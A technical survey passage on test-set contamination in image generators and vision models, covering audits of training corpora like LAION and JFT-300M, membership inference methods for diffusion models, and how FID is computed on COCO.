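*F* = *p*·*D* + (1 − *p*)·*R*, which gives *D* − *R* = (*F* − *R*) / *p*.

With *F* = 79.2, *R* = 79.3 and *p* = 0.11, the model was about one point less accurate on the duplicated images than on the others. Allowing for rounding, the difference is between zero and two points. The same calculation for the model without JFT-300M gives a difference of less than one point either way, so the duplicated images were not unusually hard. If the first model had memorised them in a way that helped, it should have done better on them.

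That is good evidence against a large effect in this setting, where the contamination was mostly in the images. JFT-300M has its own automatic labels in 18,291 categories, while the test used ImageNet's 1,000. The COCO score is not a simple average over images, so the formula doesn't apply to it, and the 0.3-point drop is consistent with a small benefit from contamination. Both results are weak evidence about image generators, which have to produce pictures like the test photographs instead of labelling them.

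### The searches of LAION-400M

Google never released JFT-300M, but anyone can search LAION's data. An August 2025 audit by Ramos and colleagues found that LAION-400M contained copies or near-duplicates of images from every benchmark they tested. The total rates were 4.59% for COCO, 1.81% for Flickr30k, 4.64% for ImageNet, 9.60% for TextCaps and 10.67% for OpenImages. If the COCO rate holds for the 30,000 photographs in a typical FID test, about 1,380 of them have a match in LAION-400M.

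Most of the matches are near-duplicates. In ImageNet's validation set, the team found 271 exact copies and used a group of 2,281 images to study near-duplicates. Exact copies were most common in the TextCaps and OpenImages test sets, at about 3%, but these rates are not independent because TextCaps is a subset of OpenImages. Flickr30k has the lowest rate even though its images come from Flickr like the others, so the shared source cannot fully explain the overlap.

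An earlier search of the same corpus gave similar figures. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), the study behind the OpenCLIP family of open CLIP models, compared LAION-400M with its test sets by perceptual hash. Ramos and colleagues summarise the result as an overlap of 1% to 5%. Perceptual hashes and CLIP embeddings make different mistakes, so their rough agreement is some evidence that the true rate for many benchmarks is a few per cent.

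These rates do not apply to LAION-5B, parts of which were used to train Stable Diffusion. LAION-5B has about 14 times as many image-text pairs, so each test photograph has more chances to appear in it.

### What people found when they checked

Three audits from 2026 also checked the flagged images by hand, which was not done for the rates above. Their results show that a count of matches can be misleading.

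In *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to match images with long captions. Their training images came from YFCC15M, a part of YFCC100M, and from CC3M and CC12M, two collections of captioned web pictures. They compared this training data with 25,417 test images, following DataComp's method with Yokoo's copy detector and the same threshold. The detector flagged 1,195 pairs. The team reviewed them and confirmed that 15 of the test images (0.06%) were copies.

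About 90% of the matches were true copies in the competition data that DataComp used to choose the threshold, compared with little more than 1% here. If the team had skipped the inspection, it might have reported an overlap of up to 4.7%, close to the rate for COCO in LAION-400M. Removing the 15 images changed the average score of each of three models by at most 0.02 points, but removing so few images could hardly have changed it more.

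Medical images cause even more false matches, because scans of the same body part look alike. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) compared SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans, with figures from medical papers. One image encoder flagged 19.8% of the SLAKE images and another flagged 4.2%. On inspection, every flagged image had been matched to a different patient's scan of the same type, taken from the same angle. In the search-agent study, *Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents*, a perceptual hash flagged 51 candidate matches for 2,371 test images, all of them false.

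Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, used a loose threshold: they counted a test image as contaminated if its CLIP similarity to a training image exceeded 0.9, with no further check on the match. They compared three benchmarks for vision-language models with three training sets, and the highest rate was 84.46%. They also had GPT-4 judge whether the caption of the similar training image gave away the answer to the test question. By that measure, up to 33.13% of a benchmark had contaminated text as well.

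| Audit | Training data | Test data | Method | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2017 | JFT-300M | COCO, ImageNet, Pascal VOC | Image embeddings | COCO 20.6%, ImageNet 11.1%, Pascal VOC 4.1% (2007) and 5.8% (2012) |
| *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, December 2022 | LAION-400M | Several recognition and retrieval tests | Perceptual hash | 1% to 5% |
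| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | LAION-100M, CC3M, COCO captions | SEEDBench, MMBench, MME | CLIP similarity above 0.9 | Up to 84.46% |
| Ramos and colleagues, August 2025 | LAION-400M | Five photo collections | CLIP similarity of at least 0.95 | COCO 4.59%, Flickr30k 1.81%, ImageNet 4.64%, TextCaps 9.60%, OpenImages 10.67% |
| *Bee*, October 2025 | Honey-Data-15M | 66,682 samples | Perceptual hash for images, text hash for instructions | 29 samples (0.04%) |
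| *Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents*, May 2026 | Data for a search agent | 2,371 images | Perceptual hash, then inspection | 51 candidates, none confirmed |
| *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, June 2026 | Figures from medical papers | SLAKE | Two image encoders, then inspection | 19.8% or 4.2% flagged, all of them different patients |
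| Woo and colleagues, 2026 | CC3M, CC12M, YFCC15M | 25,417 images | Yokoo's detector, then inspection | 15 images (0.06%) |
| *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, November 2026 | Spica training set | Polaris test samples | Pixel hash and identical caption | 68.4% |

### Why the rates differ so much

Overlap depends more on the source of the training data than on its size. Ramos and colleagues cite an earlier check of a large Instagram collection that found less than 1% overlap with the validation sets of COCO, ImageNet, CUB and the scene dataset Places. People post different pictures on Instagram than on Flickr, so a corpus from one site contains few pictures from the other. JFT-300M and LAION-400M cover the wider web, where Flickr pictures also circulate.

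A benchmark's age also affects how much overlap there is. COCO appeared in 2014, years before LAION's crawl, so its photographs had time to spread to blogs and dataset pages. The long-caption tests that Woo and colleagues used date from 2024, and all three of their training image collections are older, so no page displaying the finished tests could have supplied those images. A test photograph could be in the collections only if someone had posted it elsewhere earlier, which helps explain why they found so few copies.

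The audit by Yang and colleagues found the highest rate of image overlap, 84%, but it also used the loosest CLIP threshold, and two different pictures of similar things can have a similarity of 0.9. The whole 84% shouldn't be attributed to false matches, because a benchmark that takes its images from one of the training sets would have a high rate at any threshold, and Yang and colleagues included COCO's captioned images among those sets. The two explanations are hard to separate without inspecting the matches.

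Researchers choose thresholds to suit their purpose. Ramos and colleagues set theirs high to avoid false matches. Sun and colleagues wanted to know whether their results held up without duplicates. A false match meant losing one test image out of thousands, while a missed copy could have undermined their conclusion. They don't state their threshold, but they had reason to choose a loose one.

The largest gap between comparable audits is hard to interpret. They found 21% of COCO photographs in JFT-300M but less than 5% in LAION-400M, although the two corpora are of similar size. Google may have collected more Flickr pictures, the LAION search may have missed many altered copies, or the JFT-300M search may have counted look-alikes. Running one detector over both corpora and inspecting a sample of the matches would settle the question, but outsiders cannot do that with JFT-300M.

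The measured overlap can double depending on what is counted. Spica's training set contains 68.4% of the Polaris test samples but 32% of the test set's distinct image-caption pairs. The figures differ because Polaris stores each human rating as a separate sample, and the pairs that also appear in Spica's training set are the ones with several ratings. The larger figure is the relevant one for a judge model's score, because that score is calculated over the ratings.

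A few per cent is a reasonable working estimate of the overlap between an old benchmark of Flickr photographs and a large general web corpus. The overlap could be several times higher, as in JFT-300M, and a hand check could also lower the estimate. The very low rates come from newer tests or from training sets that developers assembled more selectively, so they are weak evidence of how much of COCO a web crawl contains.

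### What developers disclose

The first DALL-E paper is still unusually open about its training data's overlap with COCO and CUB. Zhou and colleagues claim that there is no overlap at all for Corgi, but they don't explain in that sentence how they made sure. The method matters because part of their data came from LAION-5B, whose English portion includes COCO images, as Hataya and colleagues point out. Removing those images required finding them first, and even good copy detectors miss some.

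Removing copies of test images also leaves similar images in the training data. Zhou and colleagues trained a second version of Corgi with captions for only 15 million of its 900 million images, all 15 million from CC3M and CC12M. It had a slightly better FID on COCO than the full version, 10.60 against 10.88, although its pictures looked worse and followed the prompts less closely. They suspect that the captioned images include many similar to COCO's, and they warn against ranking generators by FID alone.

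In its narrower sense, "zero-shot" means only that COCO was not among the training datasets. This rules out the most direct form of full contamination, but copies could still come from Flickr, dataset pages, other public collections or pretrained components.

Developers of models that read images have recently published more detailed contamination checks. The reports on *Bee* and on the search agent give both the method and the number of matches, and Woo and colleagues list the file name of every copy they confirmed, so others can remove the same images. Wiedmann and colleagues also report contamination statistics for FineVision. Developers still run most of these checks on their own models. Ramos and colleagues note that developers often conclude the effect is minimal, and argue for independent audits because other people later use the same models and datasets for purposes the developers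 didn't test.

Some reports on image generators do not mention overlap. In their June 2026 report on the NVIDIA generator, Li and colleagues describe their training data in some detail but mention no search for test images. They used 137 million pairs from LAION-2B, COYO-700M (another large public collection of web pictures with text) and two smaller sets, BLIP3o-60k and ShareGPT4o-Image. They removed sexual or otherwise unsuitable prompts, low-resolution images, unattractive images and pairs in which the text fitted the picture badly. One of their tests, MJHQ-30k, uses FID, which requires reference images that could have entered the training data. One report cannot establish what the makers of other leading generators do, but this one shows that a new open model can still rely on LAION several years after the dataset's release.

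Readers cannot tell from the published LAION rates how many test photographs this generator saw. Its 137 million pairs are less than 5% of the roughly three billion in LAION-2B and COYO-700M together, and the filters that selected them were far from random. The resolution filter may have discarded small copies of COCO photographs while keeping larger versions from Flickr. The other filters favour clear, well-captioned photographs, which also make good test images. Qwen3-VL probably wrote new captions for any test photographs that remained, though Li and colleagues also kept original captions that fitted their pictures well. LAION-2B and COYO-700M are public, so outsiders could search them for test images, but they would need the list of selected pairs to know which copies reached the model.

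## Testing a model whose training data is hidden

The companies behind most commercial image generators don't publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it for copies of test photographs. They can still query the model and look for signs that it trained on a particular picture, which is called membership inference. Researchers call the training images members and all other images non-members. They usually call the methods attacks because they developed them to study privacy and the unauthorised use of copyrighted pictures, but the same methods can also check for contamination.

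### Reading the model's error

The simplest method repeats one step of diffusion training on the suspected picture. To check whether Stable Diffusion trained on the moped photograph from COCO, for example, a tester mixes the photograph's latent *x* with random noise *ε*:

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x* + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ε*

Here *t* is a step number and *a*ₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as *t* rises, so a higher *t* means more noise. The tester gives the model the mixture, the step number and a caption *c*, and the model predicts the noise. Because the tester knows the true noise, the error is easy to compute:

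*L*(*x*, *t*, *ε*) = ‖*ε* − *f*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*)‖²

Training reduces this error on the training images, so it should be lower for members than for non-members. The tester classes the moped photograph as a member if its error falls below a chosen threshold.

The error also depends on the random noise, so testers often average several draws. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2023) used five draws and measured the basic loss at step 100, where earlier work had got its best results. Two popular variants remove the randomness. PIA replaces the random noise with the model's own noise prediction for the clean image. SecMI brings the image to a given noise level by a fixed procedure, takes one step further and one step back, and measures how much these two steps changed the noised image.

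*Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three methods measure the distance between a target image and the model's reconstruction of it, and that this distance depends heavily on fine detail. In tests on COCO photographs, fine detail made up 60% of the signal in the training images that the basic loss method missed, and 42% in the images outside the training data that it wrongly flagged. The methods can therefore miss a training photograph full of gravel and leaves, or wrongly flag a plain photograph that the model never trained on. Lian and colleagues reduce the problem by filtering out most of the fine detail before measuring the distance.

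*DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) helps explain what the error measures by deriving the predictions of an ideal denoiser, the one with the lowest possible average error, for a finite training set. This denoiser reconstructs any noisy input as a weighted average of the training images, with the most weight on the closest ones. If the moped photograph is in the training set and nothing else there resembles it, the average for a noisy version of it is almost exactly the photograph. A near-duplicate in the training set would also pull the average towards the photograph, so a low error cannot distinguish an exact copy from the next frame the photographer took. This matters little for contamination checks, since both count as contamination.

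An image outside the training set can also lie close to the average of many similar training images, so DIME adds a second measure that estimates how widely those images are spread. Real generators trained on billions of images are far from the ideal denoiser, which would have to store its whole training set.

### What the tester needs access to

Computing the basic loss requires the model's noise prediction at a noise level the tester chooses. Anyone can get that from a downloadable model, but most commercial services return only finished pictures.

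| Method | Access needed | Sign of training |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | The model's parameters | A classifier trained on the model's gradients recognises members |
| Basic loss, PIA, SecMI, DIME | Predictions at chosen noise levels | Low prediction or reconstruction error |
| ReDiffuse | A service that makes variations of an uploaded image | The average of several variations is close to the original |
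| SD-MIA | Text prompts and finished images | Reworded captions still produce pictures close to the original |

Papers label these levels of access as white-box, grey-box and black-box, but they define the terms differently. Dubiński and colleagues class the basic loss as white-box, while Lian and colleagues call it grey-box. In *Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) present ReDiffuse, which they designed for services that keep the denoising network private.

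A more powerful approach trains many "shadow" copies of the model on different random subsets of the data, then compares an image's error between copies that trained on it and copies that didn't. This corrects for images that are easy or hard for the model regardless of whether it trained on them. The approach requires several dozen copies, and Dubiński and colleagues cite an estimate of $600,000 to train one Stable Diffusion model, so the total cost would be well over $10 million.

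### Two measures of success

Researchers test a method on images that they know were or weren't in the model's training data. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the method rates a random training image as more likely to be in the training data than a random image from outside it. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect method gives 100%.

AUC describes performance across all thresholds, including those that wrongly flag half of the non-members, but a claim about a single photograph needs a strict threshold. The second common measure is therefore the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, the share of members a method finds when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members; random guessing would find 1% of members.

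In most experiments, researchers set the threshold using labelled members and non-members of the same model's training set. Someone testing a closed generator has no confirmed list of members. The 1% false-positive rate also holds only if the non-members used to set the threshold resemble the test photographs.

### Why the early results did not carry over

Hu and Pang (2023), in *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models*, present their work as the first systematic study of the problem and report remarkable performance for attacks based on the loss and on likelihood. But researchers at the time mostly tested small models trained on the same pictures hundreds of times, or large models fine-tuned on a small collection.

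Liang and You (2024) report in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* that one commonly tested model made 4,096 passes over 25,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 collection, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 made one pass over about 600 million images. A model's error on its training images is far below its error on new images after thousands of passes, but only slightly below it after one. Liang and You suggest that random variation in the error may be larger than this small gap.

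Dubiński and colleagues showed the difference by applying the same methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after fine-tuning it on 633 pictures of Pokémon. A test using one variant of the reconstruction error identified 99.5% of the members in the fine-tuned model's training data at a 1% false positive rate. The same test identified only 2.4% on the unmodified model, using members and non-members from LAION.

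Experiments by Lian and colleagues show that repetition makes training images much easier to detect. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 2,500 COCO photographs for 150,000 steps of one image each, or about 60 passes over each photograph. The basic loss then had an AUC of 88%. With half as many steps, or about 30 passes, it gave only a weak signal. The AUC fell to 64%, and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives fell from 4.8% to 1.6%.

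Fine-tuned models remain easier targets, including for methods that need less access. *Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) exploits the fact that Stable Diffusion's training never reduces an image to pure noise. Even at the last noising step, the mixture still contains the original picture at about 7% of its strength. The method uses the public pretrained model to turn a suspected image into matching starting noise, then gives that noise to the fine-tuned model. If the image was in the fine-tuning data, the output tends to resemble it. The best results were an AUC of 90% and detection of 21.8% of the fine-tuning images at a 1% false positive rate. This could help if a developer had fine-tuned a public generator on a small set that included test photographs, but it doesn't apply to a photograph that appeared once among billions in the original training.

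### LAION-mi

To test these methods on a pretrained generator, researchers need images that the developers could have trained on but didn't. Stable Diffusion's developers set none aside. Dubiński and colleagues therefore built LAION-mi, a test collection whose members come from the English LAION data used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4. The non-members come from LAION image-caption pairs whose captions LAION had machine-translated into English from other languages.

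Some of the foreign-language pairs contained the same pictures as the English data. For each of 160,000 candidates, the team searched LAION-5B for up to 40 similar images. They discarded about three quarters of the candidates for being too similar to a picture in the English data, which left 42,500. They checked 300 of these by hand and found no duplicates, which implies a duplicate rate below about 1%.

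The captions were a bigger problem. The non-members' captions had been machine-translated, which left enough traces for a simple classifier to tell members from non-members with 90% accuracy without using the generator. The team trained a series of classifiers to spot the difference and kept only the members that all of them mistook for non-members. This reduced about 5 million members to 40,000, whose captions a classifier could barely distinguish from the translated ones.

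On this collection, a test using the basic loss identified 1.9% of members at 1% false positives. The best method identified 2.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points across random subsets. Another method, which needs no access to the model's internals, generates a picture from the caption and compares its pixels with the original. It identified 0.35% of members, fewer than the 1% expected from guessing.

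About 10% of LAION's links were already dead, so some images labeled as members may never have been used to train the model. That would weaken the results a little, but it cannot explain a fall from 99.5% to 2.4%.

### CopyMark and the classifier that ignores the model

Liang and You's benchmark, CopyMark, covers several pretrained generators. It includes a control that many earlier studies lacked, an ordinary image classifier trained to separate members from non-members by appearance. This "blind" classifier never queries the generator, so its success must come from differences between the two sets of images.

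Earlier studies had often compared LAION images, as members of Stable Diffusion's training data, with COCO photographs as non-members. LAION includes advertisements, posters and product pictures, while COCO consists of everyday photographs, so a method could score well by recognising everyday photographs. In CopyMark's version of the comparison, PIA had an AUC of 76% and found 31% of members at a 1% false positive rate, which would be impressive for a pretrained model. But on new images, the blind classifier found 90% of the members while wrongly flagging 12% of the COCO photographs.

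The comparison is also flawed here because it treats COCO photographs as absent from the training data. Searches of LAION found copies or near-duplicates of a few per cent of them.

When both groups came from LAION, the AUCs of PIA, SecMI and a third error-based method fell to 51% to 54%, and the methods identified 1.3% to 1.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Results were similar on CommonCanvas-XL, a generator trained on openly licensed pictures, and on Kohaku-XL, which a developer had fine-tuned for one pass on 5.2 million comic images.

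GSA, which needs full access to the model, did better on Stable Diffusion. On new images, one version flagged 70% of members and 27% of non-members. The blind classifier did much worse on the same images, so GSA may have detected an effect of training. However, GSA had to learn from thousands of known members, and on Kohaku-XL it flagged 57% of members and 42% of non-members. On both models, it made too many errors to support a claim that a particular photograph was in the training data.

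### Results from 2025 and 2026

Lian and colleagues' work on fine detail, which first appeared in 2025, includes another test on pretrained models. They ran the basic loss, PIA and SecMI on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members from LAION-mi. The AUCs were 51% to 53%, and the methods found 0.2% to 1.4% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Filtering out fine detail, which had helped greatly on fine-tuned models, raised the AUC by less than half a percentage point on average.

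*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SD-MIA, a newer method that performs better and changes the caption instead of the image. A language model rewrites the caption in three ways, altering the wording, the artistic style or the subject. The generator makes ten pictures from each version, and software compares them with the suspected image. Qi and colleagues argue that a generator trained on an image tends to associate it with a range of similar captions, so it should still produce something close to the original when the wording changes slightly. If the image was not in the training data, the pictures should vary more.

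On LAION-mi, SD-MIA had an AUC of about 66% for three early versions of Stable Diffusion and found 14% to 17% of members at a 5% false positive rate. Six of the seven older methods in the comparison had AUCs between 48% and 56%, and the seventh reached about 60%. Qi and colleagues also tested SD-MIA on Infinity, which generates images piece by piece instead of by diffusion. SD-MIA had an AUC of 59% there and found 6.2% of members at a stricter 1% false positive rate.

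Some methods now do better than chance on pretrained generators, but even the best of them can't reliably identify one training image among billions. Do and Alabi's DIME, from August 2026, finds up to three times as many training images as earlier methods at a 1% false positive rate, and can work with only two queries. But they tested it on models trained on CIFAR, STL10-U, CelebA and ImageNet, so it doesn't settle the matter for web-scale models.

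| Source | Model | Non-members | AUC | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | LAION, translated captions | Not given | 0.35–2.5% at 1% false positives |
| Liang and You, error-based methods | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | COCO | 59–76% | 21–31% at 1% |
| Liang and You, error-based methods | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION, translated captions | 51–54% | 1.3–1.6% at 1% |
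| Lian and colleagues, unfiltered | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | LAION, translated captions | 51–53% | 0.2–1.4% at 1% |
| Qi and colleagues, SD-MIA | Stable Diffusion 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 | LAION, translated captions | 66% | 14–17% at 5% |
| Qi and colleagues, SD-MIA | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Flickr photographs from 2025 | 67% | 18% at 5% |

### Differences in date and style

The last row of the table shows why a clean comparison is hard to build. For newer models, Qi and colleagues used images from LAION-2B as members and Flickr photographs published after 1 January 2025 as non-members. Splitting by date is attractive because a photograph taken after a model finished training cannot be in its training data. *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2025) uses a similar design, drawing infringed examples mostly from well-known datasets and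 non-infringed ones from recent uploads.

But new photographs can differ from old ones in camera, resolution, editing and subject, and a method may detect those differences instead of whether the model trained on an image. Qi and colleagues filtered the two groups to make them more alike, and a simple classifier using CLIP embeddings then separated them with only 52% accuracy.

Their results suggest that a difference between the groups remained. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, SecMI had an AUC of 35% and the basic loss 42%. A method that didn't work should score close to 50%. Scores this far below 50% mean that the 2025 photographs tended to have lower errors than the LAION images, the opposite of what training should cause. The most likely explanation is that the groups differ in something CLIP largely ignores, such as fine detail, which strongly affects these errors. SD-MIA relies on a different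 signal, so this difference may not explain its score of 67%, but the difference does make that score less convincing.

A similar doubt applies to LAION-mi, because its non-members have translated captions and SD-MIA works by rewriting captions. However, Qi and colleagues found that SD-MIA performed only slightly worse when captions from a captioning model replaced the original text, which suggests that translation is not the main reason for SD-MIA's success.

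They also tested DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, assuming that LAION images were in the training data. The makers of these systems haven't published that data, so outsiders can't confirm which images were in it.

The ideal comparison set for a test of COCO contamination would be photographs from the same years as COCO's, chosen in the same way, that no one had ever put online. Such a set would be hard to assemble now. COCO's own unused photographs wouldn't work, because a web crawl could have collected them from Flickr too.

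### What one alarm is worth

Even with a perfectly matched comparison set, most of the images a method flags can be false positives if few images leaked. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's 10,000 photographs are in the training data, and that a method detects 5% of those at a false positive rate of 1%, which is close to SD-MIA's result on Infinity. The method flags 25 of the 500 leaked photographs and 95 of the other 9,500, so only 25 of the 120 flagged photographs, or about 21%, were in the training data.

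In general, if *p* is the share of test images that leaked, *T* the true-positive rate and *F* the false-positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

*pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

When a photograph sets off an alarm, the probability that it leaked rises from 5% to 21%, but an alarm is still a poor basis for decontamination. Dropping all 120 flagged photographs from the test would remove 95 that had not leaked and leave 475 of the 500 that had.

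A looser threshold finds more of the leaked images but makes each flag less reliable. If 500 of 10,000 photographs leaked, a method that finds 15% of them at a 5% false positive rate would flag 75 leaked photographs and 475 others, so about 14% of its flags would be correct. This is roughly SD-MIA's detection rate at that false positive rate on the early Stable Diffusion models.

The total number of alarms can also be evidence of contamination. With no leaked images, the first method would flag about 100 of the 10,000 photographs, give or take 10. A count of 120 is two standard deviations higher, which is some evidence that the benchmark is contaminated, even though no single photograph stands out. But a false-positive rate of 1.2% on these photographs, instead of 1%, would produce the same count without any contamination.

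### Pooling many images

Testers can use more of this information by comparing average scores instead of counting alarms. Suppose the images in a suspect group have scores that are higher on average than those in a comparison group by *d* standard deviations, and each group has *n* images. The difference between the averages, measured in standard errors, is

*z* = *d* · √(*n*/2)

With *d* = 0.05 and *n* = 5,000, *z* is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. A difference at least that large would arise by chance in about 1% of comparisons between groups drawn from the same distribution. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations corresponds to an AUC of about 51% for a single image, which is too weak to be useful, but pooling the images makes the signal fairly strong.

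It does the same for any other difference between the groups. If the suspect photographs are slightly plainer than the comparison photographs, and this shifts their scores by 0.05 standard deviations, *z* is again 2.5, even with no contamination. Adding images doesn't help distinguish contamination from plainness, because with 50,000 in each group *z* would be 7.9 in both cases.

The calculation is also a problem for benchmarks because it assumes an average shift of 0.05 standard deviations across the whole suspect group. If only 5% of a benchmark's images leaked, each leaked image must shift by a full standard deviation to produce that average. The methods tested so far produce much smaller shifts. An AUC of 53% corresponds to a shift of about 0.11 standard deviations per member, assuming normally distributed scores. At that AUC and 5% contamination, a tester would need about 440,000 images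 in each group to reach a *z* of 2.5, and COCO has only 328,000. With SD-MIA's AUC of 66%, about 15,000 per group would be enough, provided that the two groups match almost perfectly.

### Tests of whole datasets

Methods designed to test whole datasets usually address a simpler question, whether the developer trained on a given collection. The best-known is copyrighted data identification, or CDI, which combines the scores of existing membership methods with new measurements, passes them to a scoring model and applies a statistical test. *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2024) reports that a data owner with as few as 70 images can determine with more than 99% confidence whether a diffusion model trained on them. Qi and colleagues also tested SD-MIA on sets of 30 images, and its AUC for telling training sets from other sets exceeded 95%.

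Pooling should achieve roughly that. If SD-MIA's 66% on single images comes from independent, normally distributed scores, averaging 30 of them gives an AUC of about 99%. A test on a set of images can therefore succeed even if the model has memorised none of them.

An artist might reasonably suspect that a crawler took a whole portfolio, and could use unpublished works for comparison. But if only a few per cent of COCO's photographs reached the model, through Flickr and blogs, most of the suspect set was not in the training data, and the signal is weaker. These tests are better suited to checking whether a developer trained on the whole of COCO's training or validation set, perhaps as part of another public collection.

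Finding a comparison set is the hard part here too. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) proposes a dataset-level test that needs neither shadow models nor held-out data. This would remove a major obstacle for old benchmarks, since no one kept a matching set of COCO-like photographs offline.

### A control model

Testers can also run a second model that is unlikely to have trained on the test data. If it shows the same signal, training on the test is probably not the cause. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, a June 2026 audit of models that answer questions about medical images, shows how much this control can change the conclusions. The audit combines an image search with three tests of the models' behaviour.

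The image search flagged only 20 distinct scans in SLAKE. It had matched 19 of them to different patients, and the remaining match was ambiguous. To check whether the flagged images made questions easier, the audit also measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answer. Two of the four models did slightly better on the flagged images and two did slightly worse. The differences were too small and inconsistent to suggest an advantage.

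One of the behavioural tests could not distinguish memorisation from differences in how models assign probabilities. It flagged a question when a model gave the answer an unusually high probability compared with the group's median. This happened for about 24% of SLAKE's questions with each of two models, CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision. When the auditors added BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model with no documented training on medical questions, the test flagged nearly 20% of the questions for that model too. A related test, which checked whether the same questions were unusually easy for different models, failed for the same reason.

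Another test, which held up better, compares the probability a model gives to the benchmark in its published order with the probability it gives to 10,000 shuffled versions. A model that never trained on the benchmark should give the published order about the same probability as the shuffled ones. Qwen2.5-VL gave SLAKE's published order a significantly higher probability (*p* = 0.0005), and two control models did not. This is fairly good evidence that Qwen2.5-VL had trained on SLAKE's text. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, LLaVA-OneVision also gave the published order a higher probability, but so did BLIP-2. The auditors attribute this to PathVQA's grouping of questions about the same slide.

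The order test is hard to apply to image generators because they draw each prompt separately and give no probability for a list of questions. Testers can still use a control model. If COCO photographs have unusually low errors on one generator, a tester could measure the same photographs on another whose open training data contains no known copies. If the errors are just as low there, the photographs are probably easy for any generator. If they are low only on the suspected model, contamination becomes more likely, though differences in architecture or in the rest of the training data could still explain the gap.

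### Getting the picture back

The most convincing evidence is a generated copy of the test photograph. If a generator given a caption about a moped produces the same rider in the same position, with the same clouds and the same bridge, the match is not plausibly a coincidence. This evidence doesn't require a threshold calibrated on images known to be in or out of the training data, and anyone can compare the two pictures. Logos and standard product shots require more care, because a close match may come from many similar training images.

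Such copies are rare. Webster recovered fewer than 100 exact ones from two versions of Stable Diffusion, and a photograph that appears only once in a web corpus is unlikely to be recovered. Extraction also takes a lot of computation because, as Dubiński and colleagues point out, the standard approach generates hundreds of images per prompt. At 300 images per caption, a COCO test with 30,000 captions would require 9 million. When a model has memorised a picture, its noise predictions with and without the caption differ sharply, according to work by Wen and colleagues (2024), as described by Lian and colleagues. If those predictions are accessible, a tester could rank the captions by that difference and generate images only for the highest-ranked, which would take less computation.

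Image-only contamination is also hard to test for. If the moped photograph entered the training data with the photographer's own title, the model may reproduce it when prompted with that title but not with COCO's caption about a man with a red helmet. The tester would have to guess the original text, so failing to extract the photograph is very weak evidence that the model never trained on it.

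## What leaked images do to the Fréchet Inception Distance

Finding test photographs in a training corpus does not show how much they change a generator's score. OpenAI researchers checked two of the company's generators for an effect on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on COCO and found little or none. But their method would have missed even a large amount of copying because of how FID is calculated.

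### The formula

To calculate FID, software passes every picture in the real and generated sets through Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and keeps 2,048 numbers from one of the network's last layers. These numbers, called features, roughly describe what a picture contains and how it looks. For each set, the software calculates the average of every feature and a covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how closely each pair of features varies together. The distance is

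FID = |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|² + Tr(*Σ*₁ + *Σ*₂ − 2(*Σ*₁*Σ*₂)^½)

where *μ*₁ and *Σ*₁ are the averages and covariance matrix of the real pictures, and *μ*₂ and *Σ*₂ are those of the generated ones.

The first term is the squared distance between the two averages. It grows if, for example, the generated set has fewer people or blurrier textures than the real one. The second term compares the covariance matrices and is zero when they are identical. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the exponent ½ means a matrix square root. The second term grows if the generated pictures are less varied than the real ones, even if the averages match.

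With a single feature, the formula reduces to

(*m*₁ − *m*₂)² + (*s*₁ − *s*₂)²

where *m* is the mean and *s* the standard deviation of each set.

### Variations in the COCO protocol

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the DALL-E 2 paper, describes measuring FID on COCO's validation set as standard practice. In the usual test, the model generates one 256 × 256 pixel image for each of 30,000 captions.

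Papers calculate the distance differently. Imagen's developers compared their 30,000 generated pictures with the full validation set of about 40,000 photographs, while Hsu and colleagues used only the 30,000 photographs whose captions they had sampled. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which introduced the method behind Stable Diffusion, also used 30,000 reference photographs. Some teams generate several candidates per caption and keep the best. *CogView2* (2022), which describes a generator that takes Chinese prompts, kept the best of 16, and Ramesh and colleagues kept the best of 512 for the first DALL-E.

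Scores for one model can differ greatly between papers. *GLIDE* (2021), which describes OpenAI's next generator after DALL-E, lists DALL-E's FID as about 28, but *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* lists it as 17.89. Neither table includes an explanation of its figure. The difference may be partly due to the number of candidate images generated per caption, since Ramesh and colleagues found that FID improved with more candidates, with diminishing returns after 32.

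### The checks on DALL-E and GLIDE

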